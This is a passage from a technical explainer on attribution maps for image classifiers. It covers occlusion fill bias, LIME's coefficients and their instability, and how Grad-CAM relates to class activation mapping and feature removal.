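A separate test used 21,634 pictures of people together with other objects. The networks had to list every object present. Jain and colleagues removed the people, except where they overlapped another marked object. Blacking out the people changed ResNet-50's list of the remaining objects more often than dropping them changed the transformer's list. The test resembles a real use of occlusion, in which someone removes a person from a picture to find out whether the classifier relied on them. Some of the changes may be legitimate, since a person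 is a good clue that a surfboard is nearby.

These experiments measure the classifier's answers, which can shift without changing a map. Jain and colleagues therefore made LIME maps with eight fill colours, setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they measured how many of the most important patches the two maps shared. ResNet-50's maps agreed hardly more than random ones. The fill evidently did more damage in some parts of the image than in others, although some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because LIME chooses its masks at random.

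The result probably overstates the problem for a sliding patch. LIME hides many patches at once, whereas a 64-pixel square covers about 8% of a picture 224 pixels wide. The result is more of a concern for methods that hide large parts of the picture, including RISE.

Recent work has found the same bias in medical classifiers. Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on brain scans and blacked out patches that did not contain the tumour. In some scans the answer changed from "tumour" to "healthy" with the tumour still in view. To measure the overall shift, they compared the share of answers in each class before masking ($p_c$) and after it ($q_c$):

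$$D = \sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

A value of zero means the shares stayed the same. If a classifier labeled 50% of the scans healthy before masking and 90% afterwards, $D$ would be about 0.37.

Not all of such a shift is bias, because random masks sometimes hide the tumour and "healthy" is then a reasonable answer. Sridhar and colleagues dealt with this partly by leaving the central patches unmasked, where tumours are most likely to be, and the shift towards "healthy" persisted. Their study shows that missingness bias still affected a transformer in 2026 when the fill was black, but it measured shifts in answers, not how much a map changes with the fill.

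### More realistic fills

One way to keep the altered picture from looking strange is to fill the removed regions with content from a generative model. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2019) did this in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, and *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* did the same.

Inpainting assumes that the generated content is normal for the classifier and that it lacks the evidence being tested. Qiu and colleagues doubt the first assumption, because a picture can look plausible to people and still differ from the training pictures. They also argue that the inpainting model replaces the feature with synthesized content rather than removing it. Two inpainting models could therefore produce different maps for the same classifier. Inpainting is also slow, because every mask requires a run of the generative model.

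Averaging reduces the dependence on a single fill. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, favour averaging the output over everything that could plausibly fill the gap, with likelier content counting for more:

$$\phi_R = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_V, X_R) \mid x_V\right]$$

Here $x_V$ is the visible part of the picture and $X_R$ is the possible content of the region. They argue that no other way of removing features is consistent with the standard rules of probability. In practice, this method requires a good model of what the region is likely to contain given the rest of the picture, which is hard to obtain for photographs.

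Averaging over likely replacements for a removed region can also obscure what the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier detects only snow, giving "husky" a probability of 0.90 with snow and 0.10 without it, and 90% of husky photographs contain snow. If someone removes the snow and averages the output over likely backgrounds, 90% of those backgrounds are snowy, so the average is 0.82. The snow gets an importance of only 0.08, compared with 0.80 for a fill that never contains snow.

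The opposite error arises in methods that hide several regions at once. If snow appears in 20% of all photographs, the average output with nothing visible is 0.26. Revealing only the dog raises it to 0.82, because snow is likely in a photograph of a husky. The dog gets credit for an increase of 0.56 although the classifier ignores dogs. Covert and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and write that other kinds of removal may be better for users who want to know how the model computes its answer.

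Averaging over a few fill colours takes less computation, and it helps if the errors from different colours cancel out. But in Jain and colleagues' experiments, several different fills biased ResNet-50 in much the same way, and averaging does not remove an error that all the fills share.

### Networks that accept missing patches

Other remedies change the network instead of the fill. Jain and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 on pictures with half of the patches blacked out at random. Masked pictures then resembled its training data, and its answers changed much less often when the researchers removed patches.

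Training with masks takes a moderate amount of computation for a network of this size, about 20 hours on four graphics processors, but it produces a different network. Using that network's maps to explain the original assumes that both rely on the same evidence. Training with masks could change which evidence the network uses. If the muzzle is often hidden, for example, the network may learn to rely more on the ears. The assumption is unnecessary if the developer trains with masks from the start and deploys that network.

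Transformers allow a region to be deleted instead of filled. Each patch of the image becomes a list of numbers, or token, that includes the patch's position. The later layers work on a set of tokens and do not need a full grid. Jain and colleagues computed all the tokens, deleted those for the region, and passed on the rest with their positions unchanged. Maps made this way cannot vary with the fill colour, because there is no fill.

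Dropping tokens assumes that a network trained on complete sets of tokens also handles incomplete ones sensibly. Jain and colleagues checked this by training a second transformer with half of the tokens missing. It behaved much like the first, so the assumption looks reasonable for the networks they tested. Dropping tokens may not account for the whole improvement, though. The transformer still showed much less bias than ResNet-50 when both had patches blacked out, so part of the gap comes from the type of network.

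Dropping tokens also requires access to the inside of the network. Because a token is either present or absent, the method cannot use the half-transparent masks of Fong and Vedaldi. If a region's edge runs through a patch, the whole patch must be removed. Sridhar and colleagues also tried a transformer that masks out missing patches, following Jain and colleagues, and found that a simple correction of the outputs often reduced the bias more than this approach did.

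### Correcting the output

The correction that Sridhar and colleagues propose works on the list of class scores $z$ and leaves both the picture and the network unchanged. It computes new scores

$$z' = Wz + b$$

and chooses the numbers in $W$ and $b$ so that the answers for masked pictures match the answers for the same pictures without masks as closely as possible. With four classes, that means finding only 20 numbers. Because the bias grows with the masked area, they recommend a separate correction for each level of masking. LIME maps of brain scans scored better after the correction, in a test of whether the marked regions were enough to maintain the original confidence.

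Matching the unmasked answer assumes that masking should usually leave the answer unchanged. This is sensible for small random masks but doubtful for large ones that hide the tumour. The correction also doesn't take the mask's location into account. It can counter a general bias towards "healthy", but two masks that produce the same scores get the same correction, even if one covered the tumour and the other covered background.

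Qiu and colleagues instead adjust each occlusion according to how normal the altered picture looks. A separate network compares the picture with typical members of each class and gives it a score $s$. The scale runs from 0, for a picture no more normal than plain grey, to 1, for one at least as normal as the original. The importance of a region becomes

$$\phi_R = f(x) - s \, f(x_{\setminus R})$$

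If the original picture has a probability of 0.90, the covered one has 0.80, and $s$ is 0.5, the importance is 0.50 instead of 0.10. An abnormal-looking fill thus raises the importance of a region. This makes sense if the classifier is overconfident about strange pictures, the error Qiu and colleagues set out to fix. But the off-distribution objection is mainly that the hole makes scores fall too far, and the adjustment lowers them further. Hiding the object probably also makes a picture less typical of its class, so $s$ may partly measure the loss of the object.

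Qiu and colleagues tested two networks on two collections of pictures, deleting pixels in the order given by each map and tracking the probability. The adjusted occlusion maps did better in one of the four combinations and worse in the other three. They did better in all four on a modified version of the test, but that version uses the same score $s$. The 39 people in a separate study preferred the adjusted maps, though their preference doesn't show that the maps identify what the classifier used.

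### Removal as one choice among three

Covert and colleagues describe 26 explanation methods as combinations of three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to track, and how to summarise the effects. The methods below all track the model's prediction, so they differ only in how they remove features and how they summarise the effects.

| Method | What replaces the region | Summary of the effects |
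|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | Zeros | Drop after removing one region |
| PredDiff | Average over likely content | Drop after removing one region |
| RISE | Zeros | Average output when the region is visible |
| LIME | A default value | Weights in a simple additive model |
| Deletion game | Blur | A part whose removal lowers the output |
| Extremal perturbations | Blur | A part that keeps the output high |
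| Minimal image representation | Extended pixel values | A part that keeps the output high |
| FIDO-CA (Chang and colleagues) | Inpainting | A part that keeps the output high |

PredDiff differs from the sliding patch only in how it removes a region, and the last three methods differ from each other only in what fills the gap. The same is true of six methods in the full list that use Shapley values. The sliding patch and RISE use the same fill but summarize the results differently. When two maps of the same picture disagree, it is worth checking the fill before concluding that one method is better.

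Covert and colleagues tried this kind of mixing on a model that predicts income from 12 facts about a person. They combined six ways of removing a fact with five summaries and compared the 30 explanations for one person. The four removal methods that considered how common values are in the data often gave similar results. Using fixed default values or values drawn evenly from the whole range gave different results. The test used only one person's census record, and it is much easier to estimate likely values for 12 facts than for 50,176 pixels.

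## LIME: fitting a linear model to many occlusions

LIME hides random combinations of regions, as RISE does, then fits a simple formula to the classifier's outputs on the altered pictures. The formula has one number per region, called a coefficient, and the heat map shows the regions with the largest coefficients. The formula is called a surrogate model because it approximates the classifier near a single picture.

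### The procedure

Ribeiro and colleagues define LIME for any kind of data. For a picture $x$ it has six steps:

1. Divide the picture into $d$ superpixels.
2. Draw a random list $z'$ of $d$ ones and zeros, where a one keeps a superpixel and a zero removes it.
3. Put a fill in place of the removed superpixels and run the classifier on the altered picture $z$ to get $f(z)$.
4. Give the altered picture a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
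5. After $N$ altered pictures, fit a linear surrogate $g(z') = w_0 + w_1 z'_1 + \dots + w_d z'_d$ to the weighted results.
6. Display the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

The fit in the fifth step is the solution of

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The sum adds the surrogate's squared errors, each multiplied by its picture's weight $\pi_x$. $D$ is a distance from the original, and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. With a small width, only the pictures closest to the original have much weight. The term $\Omega$ keeps the surrogate simple by allowing at most $K$ nonzero coefficients. Trying every set of $K$ superpixels would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose the set with the lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then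 fit their coefficients by ordinary least squares.

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) sets out the defaults of the standard software, which differs from this description in several ways. An algorithm called quickshift groups pixels that are close together and similar in colour into superpixels. For each altered picture, the program keeps each superpixel with probability one half and otherwise fills it with its own average colour. It makes 1,000 altered pictures and fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients towards zero but does not limit their number. Users usually display the top five superpixels.

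Quickshift produced about 60 superpixels per photograph in Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* used 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples when they timed LIME on random forests and 15,000 in some of their tests on text.

The best-known picture from Ribeiro and colleagues shows a dog with an acoustic guitar. The Inception network gave it a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". Ribeiro and colleagues fitted a separate surrogate for each label, with $K$ set to 10. The superpixels for "electric guitar" included the fretboard. They took this as the reason for the mistake, since both kinds of guitar have a fretboard.

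The last step discards information about the coefficients. A display of the top five superpixels marks them the same way whether their coefficients are 0.3 or 0.003, and it leaves out regions with negative coefficients unless the user asks for them in another colour.

### What a coefficient measures

Suppose that every altered picture has the same weight, that there is no penalty on the coefficients, and that the number of samples is very large. Garreau and Mardaoui show that the coefficient of superpixel $j$ is then

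$$\beta_j = 2\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z'_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\bigr) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid z'_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid z'_j = 0]$$

The second form follows from the first because the superpixel is kept on a coin flip and so appears in half of the pictures. The coefficient is the average output with the superpixel present minus the average output with it removed. A sliding patch measures this difference once, with the rest of the image visible, while LIME averages it over all combinations of the other superpixels.

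The first term in the formula is the value that RISE would give the region if it used the same superpixels and fill. LIME subtracts the overall average and doubles the result, so the two methods rank the regions in the same order. Because of the subtraction, a region that the classifier ignores gets zero instead of 7.5 or 2.5 as in the RISE example.

Ribeiro and colleagues found some evidence that averaging over backgrounds helps. They trained text classifiers on book and DVD reviews and limited each classifier to using at most ten words per review, so they knew which words it had used. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. A procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often didn't change the tree's prediction.

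### The two toy rules

The section on occlusion described one rule under which the classifier needs only one of regions A and B, and another under which it needs both. These rules show what information the averaging loses. We can do the fit by hand if the outputs are 1 and 0 and the four combinations of hidden and visible regions have equal weight.

When either region is enough, the average output is 1 with A visible and 0.5 with A hidden, so A's coefficient is 0.5. When the classifier needs both regions, the averages are 0.5 and 0, so the coefficient is again 0.5. B's coefficient is also 0.5 in both cases.

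| Visible regions | Output if either suffices | Surrogate | Output if both are needed | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| A only | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B only | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The surrogates are $0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B$ and $-0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B$. They differ only in the constant, or intercept, which a heat map doesn't show. Every error has size 0.25, with opposite signs under the two rules, so the total squared error is also the same. A classifier that adds 0.5 for each region would get coefficients of 0.5 too, but with no error. The size of the error can therefore show that the regions interact, but not how they interact.

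The two rules give equal coefficients for any number of regions. If $p$ regions matter, each has the coefficient $1/2^{p-1}$, whether any one of them is enough or the classifier needs them all.

A kernel that favours the original picture gives the two cases different coefficients. If each hidden region multiplies a picture's weight by one third, the four weights are 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/9. The coefficients are then 0.25 each when either region suffices and 0.75 each when the classifier needs both. As the kernel narrows further, they approach 0 and 1, the values from covering one region at a time. LIME is therefore close to RISE when the kernel is wide and to single-region occlusion when it is narrow.

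A and B still have equal coefficients at every width, so a display of the top superpixels would mark both regions under either rule, unless these coefficients had shrunk to almost nothing. A reader would need the coefficients and the range of the output to use the difference between 0.25 and 0.75.

The software's default kernel is close to the wide end. It has a width of 0.25 and uses the cosine distance between each altered picture's list of ones and zeros and a list of all ones. With 60 superpixels, about 95% of the altered pictures hide between 22 and 38 of them and get weights from about 0.7 down to 0.3. This weighting has roughly the same effect as keeping each superpixel 51% of the time, so the default fit is less local than LIME's name suggests.

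### What the coefficients converge to

Random masks make the coefficients vary from run to run, and it isn't obvious that they settle down at all. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that they do. For any classifier with bounded output, the coefficients approach fixed values as the number of samples grows, if the ridge penalty is small enough to ignore. The number of samples that their proof requires grows with

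$$d^7 \, e^{4/\nu^2}$$

where $\nu$ is the kernel width. At 60 superpixels and the default width of 0.25, this is more than $10^{40}$. The proof needs far more samples than the method probably does, and Garreau and Mardaoui call its dependence on $d$ and $\nu$ its main limitation. It establishes that a limit exists but says nothing useful about whether 1,000 samples come near it.

In the limit, if any classifier's output is the sum of two models' outputs, its coefficients are the sums of theirs. For example, the coefficients for an ensemble that averages five networks are the averages of the five networks' coefficients.

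For a linear classifier, Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for a superpixel's LIME coefficient is the same as the formula for its importance under single-region occlusion, whatever the kernel width. The regions don't interact, so hiding one changes the classifier's output by the same amount whichever others are visible. Like the occlusion score, the coefficient depends on the fill.

The other case they solved is a shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel of a given shape is bright enough and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies inside one superpixel and the fill is black, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and the rest get 0. If the shape crosses $p$ superpixels and the kernel is wide, each of those superpixels gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$. The coefficients from five runs of the software on a handwritten digit, with 1,000 samples each, were close to these predictions.

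Because of this halving, a coefficient can be small even when the classifier depends completely on the shape. A shape contained in one superpixel gives it a coefficient of 1, but a shape split across five gives each about 0.06, and a shape split across ten gives each 0.002. A sliver of the shape in a neighbouring superpixel is enough to halve the coefficient.

Because deep networks are neither linear nor simple shape detectors, Garreau and Mardaoui approximated them with a linear function. Its weights are integrated gradients, which are gradients averaged along a path of blends between the original picture and the fill. They compared the top five superpixels from this approximation and from LIME using the Jaccard index, the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with 12 layers. For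 three large networks on photographs, it was between 0.35 and 0.43, compared with 0.05 for random choices.

An index of 0.35 means that the two lists of five share about half their items. LIME's coefficients for large networks are thus somewhat related to a known quantity, but the relation weakens as networks get more complex. It disappears for a random forest, because the forest's output changes in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

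### Differences between runs

Two runs of LIME on the same picture give different coefficients because each uses a limited number of random samples. If the samples have equal weights, each coefficient is the difference between two averages of about 500 outputs. If the outputs scatter around the surrogate with a standard deviation of 0.2, the random error of each coefficient is about 0.013. A superpixel with a coefficient of 0.3 will come first every time, but the order of superpixels at 0.01 and 0.02 will often change. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

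*S-LIME* (2021) reports this pattern in data other than images. In 100 runs of LIME on one case from a breast cancer dataset, each using 1,000 samples and selecting five features, only three features appeared consistently. For images, *SAM* found that LIME's heat maps changed with both the random seed and the number of samples. Classifiers trained to resist small changes to pixels did not give consistently steadier maps.

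In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) report much greater instability. They ran LIME with ten seeds on each of 100 ImageNet photographs. At a kernel width of 0.25, the Jaccard index for the top 20 superpixels was about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples, so two runs shared only about 11 of their 20. In one example, the index was still below 0.4 with 16,384 samples.

They trace the problem to the weights. With 20 superpixels, a typical altered picture hides ten of them and has a weight of about $10^{-70}$ under their kernel. Even a picture with one hidden superpixel, which is extremely rare, has a weight of only $10^{-7}$. The weighted errors are then so small that the ridge penalty dominates the fit and shrinks every coefficient towards zero, which leaves the ranking of the coefficients mostly noise.

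Tan and colleagues call a width of 0.25 the default, but they use it with the ordinary straight-line (L2) distance, whereas Garreau and Mardaoui describe the software as using the cosine distance. With the cosine distance, this width gives a picture with half of its superpixels hidden a weight of 0.5. The same width therefore produces an extremely narrow kernel with the L2 distance and a very wide one with the cosine distance. Tan and colleagues' result shows well what a narrow kernel does, but it probably overstates how unstable LIME is as most people run it.

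*Inpainting Insights* (2026) found less variation between runs. It ran each method ten times on each of 100 pictures, with the same superpixels every time, and scored agreement from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings. LIME scored 0.889, and two variants that fill the hidden areas with generated content scored 0.852 and 0.723. The test covered only the ten superpixels with the largest average coefficients, whose order should vary least.

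There is no agreed rule for choosing the kernel width. As *Green LIME* (2025) explains, the width should be small where the classifier's output curves sharply, but the user of a black box doesn't know where that is, and one width may not suit every picture.

### Repairs

Fixing the random seed makes LIME repeatable but hides the problem, because another seed would still give a different map. Taking more samples does reduce the error. *S-LIME* uses a statistical test to decide how many samples are enough, but Tan and colleagues say this adds a lot of computing time.

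Other repairs improve the choice of samples. *Green LIME* uses the design of experiments, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing which combinations to test. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) addresses images with many superpixels. With only a few superpixels, some masks happen to leave the object whole, but with a hundred or more, nearly every mask removes about half of it. The probability of the class then stays low, and the surrogate has almost no variation to explain. For a photograph of a hyena, the coefficients shrank and became more alike as the number of superpixels rose. Stratified sampling draws from separate groups of masks so that the rarer outputs also appear.

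Tan and colleagues build closeness into the sampling by keeping each superpixel with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and then weighting all the pictures equally. As the number of samples grows, their version converges to the same result as LIME with their kernel, and they report stable results after 200 to 400 samples.

At a width of 0.25, however, this formula hides a superpixel only once in about nine million draws. With 60 superpixels and 400 samples, nearly every run would consist of 400 copies of the untouched picture, so agreement between runs isn't evidence of a good explanation. The repair is more convincing at larger widths, where the masks hide some superpixels and the repair still needed fewer samples than LIME.

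Another version replaces the masks with small random noise, which removes the dependence on the fill. But the coefficients then measure how the output responds to slight changes, as a gradient does, rather than how it differs when a region is present or absent.

Anyone using LIME can at least measure the problem by running it several times. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for tissue images, recommends reporting the rank correlation between repeated runs.

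### The choice of superpixels

LIME never hides half a superpixel, so the choice of superpixels limits what it can test. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They trained a ResNet-50 on scanned documents and explained its answers for invoices, budgets and forms, changing only how they divided the page. The table gives the average rank correlation between runs, where 1 means the same order every time, and $R^2$, the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

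| Regions | Correlation between runs | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Boxes around text | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Grid of 4 by 4 cells | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Text boxes and a grid of 30 by 10 cells | 0.62 | 0.29 |

SLIC is another common algorithm for superpixels. Much of the difference in stability comes from the number of regions, because a surrogate with 16 coefficients needs fewer samples than one with hundreds. Stability alone is a poor reason to choose a segmentation, since a grid of four large cells would be even more stable but would reveal very little.

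The choice of regions also affected how LIME ranked the evidence. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that differ between classes, and earlier studies had found that classifiers use these codes as a shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages, and LIME ranked the code first on 15 of them when the regions were text boxes. With SLIC regions, the code was in the top five on only five of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39. An analyst looking at the SLIC maps would have missed the shortcut on most of these 15 pages.

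Telnoff and colleagues think the superpixels were too coarse and diluted the code with background. Garreau and Mardaoui's result for shape detectors suggests a different cause, since cutting the shape into pieces lowers the coefficient but including background in the same superpixel does not. Perhaps the superpixels diluted the code on some pages and split it on others. The comparison also favours the text boxes somewhat, because it started from the pages where they had ranked the code first.

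Photographs raise similar problems. *LIMEcraft* (2021) points out that one superpixel may contain parts of two different objects, and that a little noise in the picture can affect both the automatic segmentation and the resulting explanation. It lets a person draw the regions instead. This helps when an expert knows which structures to compare, but a shortcut that nobody thought to outline could stay hidden in a larger region.

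The important area in a medical scan may be tiny, so Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, adjusted quickshift by trial and error to divide mammograms into many small segments. They then compared the most important pixels according to LIME, RISE and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. On average, any two methods shared only 20% to 30% of these pixels. LIME and RISE would agree completely if they used the same regions, the same fill and equal weights, so the low overlap shows how much these choices, together with sampling error, can affect the map.

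### What a good fit means

Ribeiro and colleagues require a surrogate to have local fidelity, meaning that it behaves like the classifier near the picture. The usual measure is $R^2$ on the altered pictures, which is 1 if the surrogate reproduces every output and 0 if it does no better than a constant. For both toy rules, the surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0.67 when the altered pictures are weighted equally.

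Local fidelity is separate from stability, and *ABLE* (2025) lists them as two requirements. For example, SLIC gave steadier rankings than quickshift but a worse fit. An $R^2$ of 0.22 means that the surrogate left more than three quarters of the variation in the outputs unexplained.

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) argues that LIME's coefficients are meaningful only if the surrogate approximates the classifier well. This is right if the user treats the surrogate as a stand-in for the classifier. But with enough equally weighted samples, a coefficient is the average effect of hiding a region, however bad the fit. In the toy rules, hiding A has an effect of 1 in half of the cases and 0 in the other half, so the coefficient of 0.5 is the exact average. When the fit is poor, the average describes few of the individual cases.

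A surrogate that closely fits the classifier's outputs also fits any distortion in them. The pictures in the neighbourhood are missing about half of their content, and with some fills the outputs may partly reflect the holes. A good fit on these pictures also doesn't guarantee a good fit on the ones people care about, such as the same dog from another angle.

More fundamentally, the surrogate's only inputs are ones and zeros that mark each superpixel as present or absent. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". These inputs cannot explain that label because the tone is everywhere in the picture.

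The same gap exists inside a single region. Suppose one superpixel contains a dog's red collar and some of the fur around it, and the classifier's output is 0.9 whenever this superpixel is visible and 0.1 whenever it isn't. The surrogate $0.1 + 0.8z'$ then fits with an $R^2$ of 1. It would be the same whether the classifier had detected the buckle, the colour red or the texture of the fur. Changing the collar to blue would test whether the colour matters, but LIME doesn't generate images like that.

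## Grad-CAM: how a gradient-weighted map relates to removal

Unlike occlusion and LIME, Grad-CAM doesn't change the picture, but its map can still show the effect of removal, depending on the classifier head. With an averaging head, the value at each cell is proportional to the drop in score from deleting that cell's features. With other heads, Grad-CAM can highlight places that have no influence on the score.

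### Class activation mapping

Grad-CAM extends class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues designed for networks with an averaging head. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$ in the last convolutional layer, and let each map have $Z$ cells. If $w_k^c$ is the weight of map $k$ for the class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant called the bias, the class score is

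$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

Because every step is a sum, the order doesn't matter. Adding up the weighted feature maps at each location first gives a single grid, the class activation map:

$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j) = Z\,(s_c - b_c)$$

Zhou and colleagues added up the cells instead of averaging them and set the bias to zero, so their map sums to the score itself.

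For example, a network might have two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. One responds to a dog's ears and has a single activation of 4, in the top-left cell. The other responds to grass and has an activation of 2 in both bottom cells. The weights for "husky" are 3 and −1, and the bias is 0.5. Each map averages 1, so the score is 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The class activation map is:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
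| **Top** | 12 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −2 |

The cells add up to 8, which is four times the score minus the bias.

To use CAM on networks with other heads, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the heads and retrain the networks. Selvaraju and colleagues reported that this lowered VGG-16's accuracy by about three percentage points.

### From weights to gradients

Selvaraju and colleagues avoided the retraining by using gradients in place of the weights. Grad-CAM has five steps:

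1. Run the classifier and store the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. Work backwards from the class score to get its gradient with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map to get one weight per map.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results, and set negative totals to zero with a ReLU.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the picture by interpolation.

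In symbols, the third and fourth steps are

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

With an averaging head, the gradient is $w_k^c/Z$ at every cell, so its average is also $w_k^c/Z$. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is therefore the class activation map divided by $Z$, a factor that disappears when software rescales the colours. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, checked this on eight X-rays. After they multiplied the Grad-CAM maps by $Z$, the results differed from the class activation maps by less than 0.00002, compared with a peak value of 31.25.

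The method also works for outputs other than class scores, provided they have gradients. Selvaraju and colleagues made maps for the captions a network generated and for its answers to questions about a picture.

### What the ReLU discards

Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because they wanted the map to show only evidence for the class, and they expected negative cells to belong to other objects. Without it, the error rate in a test of finding objects rose from 59.7% to 75.0%. The ReLU is therefore useful for finding objects, but it removes information about what the score depended on. In the husky example, only the ears remain on the map, and the cells add up to 12 instead of 8. Someone looking at the map can't tell that the grass lowered the score. Selvaraju and colleagues also made maps with the signs of the gradients reversed, which highlight the regions that count against a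 class.

The ReLU and rescaling can also produce a convincing map for a class to which the network assigns almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues changed a photograph of a dog and a cat imperceptibly, after which VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" one of about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They present this as a sign of robustness, and it is useful for finding the dog, but it also means that the predicted probability of a class can't be inferred from a clear map.

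### Why the map is coarse

A Grad-CAM map has only as many cells as the feature maps it is computed from, which is 14 by 14 for VGG-16. Jacobs and colleagues explain that the resolution is low because convolutional networks usually give up spatial detail in later layers in exchange for more feature maps. This affects thin objects most. In one of Selvaraju and colleagues' examples, the map missed some bicycles, probably for this reason.

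Earlier layers have finer grids, but their filters respond to small local patterns, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps were progressively worse at locating objects in earlier layers. Zhou and colleagues instead removed some of the last layers of GoogLeNet, which changed the final grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14 cells. The error in locating objects fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, though the new network classified pictures slightly less accurately. This is a reasonable trade for someone who needs to locate objects, but it doesn't give a sharper explanation of the original network.

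Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged map by a second map, which guided backpropagation produces from modified gradients at the pixels. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) cites research showing that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input picture. The fine lines in a Guided Grad-CAM map may therefore be edges in the photograph that had little to do with the class.

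### Deleting one cell's features

With an averaging head, the class activation map gives the exact effect of removing a cell's features. Setting all the features at cell $(i,j)$ to zero lowers the score by $M_c(i,j)/Z$. In the husky example, deleting the features in the top-left cell lowers the score by 3, from 2.5 to −0.5. Deleting those in either grass cell raises it by 0.5.

Deleting several cells together also changes the score by the sum of their separate effects. Inside such a head, regions therefore cannot duplicate or depend on each other as they do in the two toy rules from the section on occlusion, though they still can in the layers before it. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) lists ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and Inception-v3 as networks with an averaging head, so the exact case covers several widely used classifiers.

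The same identity limits what the map can add. Chapagai and colleagues describe the map as a spatial rearrangement of the evidence that the score already summarises, not an independent measurement of the decision. If the score is high for a bad reason, the map spreads that same score over the grid.

### Why this is not removal of pixels

Deleting a cell's features is different from covering the pixels beneath it. Each cell draws on a patch of the picture wider than the square the map colours, and neighbouring cells share many of their pixels, so covering one square with grey would change the activations in several cells. The covered cell's activations would also take whatever values a grey square produces, which need not be zero.

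Suppose a feature map has two cells. The left cell has an activation of 4, half due to the pixels beneath it and half due to the pixels beneath the right cell. The right cell has an activation of zero. The class activation map then puts all the heat on the left, but covering the right side of the picture would halve the left cell's activation and its contribution to the score.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls reading the Grad-CAM map as a map of pixels "a huge leap of trust", but adds that convolutional networks preserve local information from layer to layer, so the map still corresponds roughly to the picture. The match is probably close enough to tell the dog's head from its tail, but not its collar from the surrounding fur.

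Selvaraju and colleagues describe the positive regions of the map as pixels whose intensity should increase to raise the score. But Grad-CAM takes gradients with respect to activations, and a stronger "ear" activation doesn't mean that the ear's pixels are brighter.

Working with features has one advantage over occlusion: it needs no fill. Khadka and colleagues argue that zero is a natural value for a missing feature because it stands for no activation. With an averaging head, the rest of the calculation is a plain sum, so an unusual combination of zeros can't cause the odd behaviour that a grey square may cause in a whole network. If several more layers follow the deleted features, such behaviour is no longer ruled out.

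### When each cell has its own weight

A fully connected head gives each cell its own weight, so the same feature can affect the score in one part of the picture and not in another. Averaging the gradients over the cells loses these differences.

If a feature map has two cells, each with an activation of 2, and the head computes the score as three times the first cell's activation, the score is 6 and the second cell has no effect on it. The gradients are 3 and 0, so Grad-CAM weights the map by their average, 1.5. Multiplying both activations by 1.5 gives a value of 3 in each cell.

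| | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 3 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 3 |
| Drop in score when the cell is zero | 6 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | 6 | 0 |

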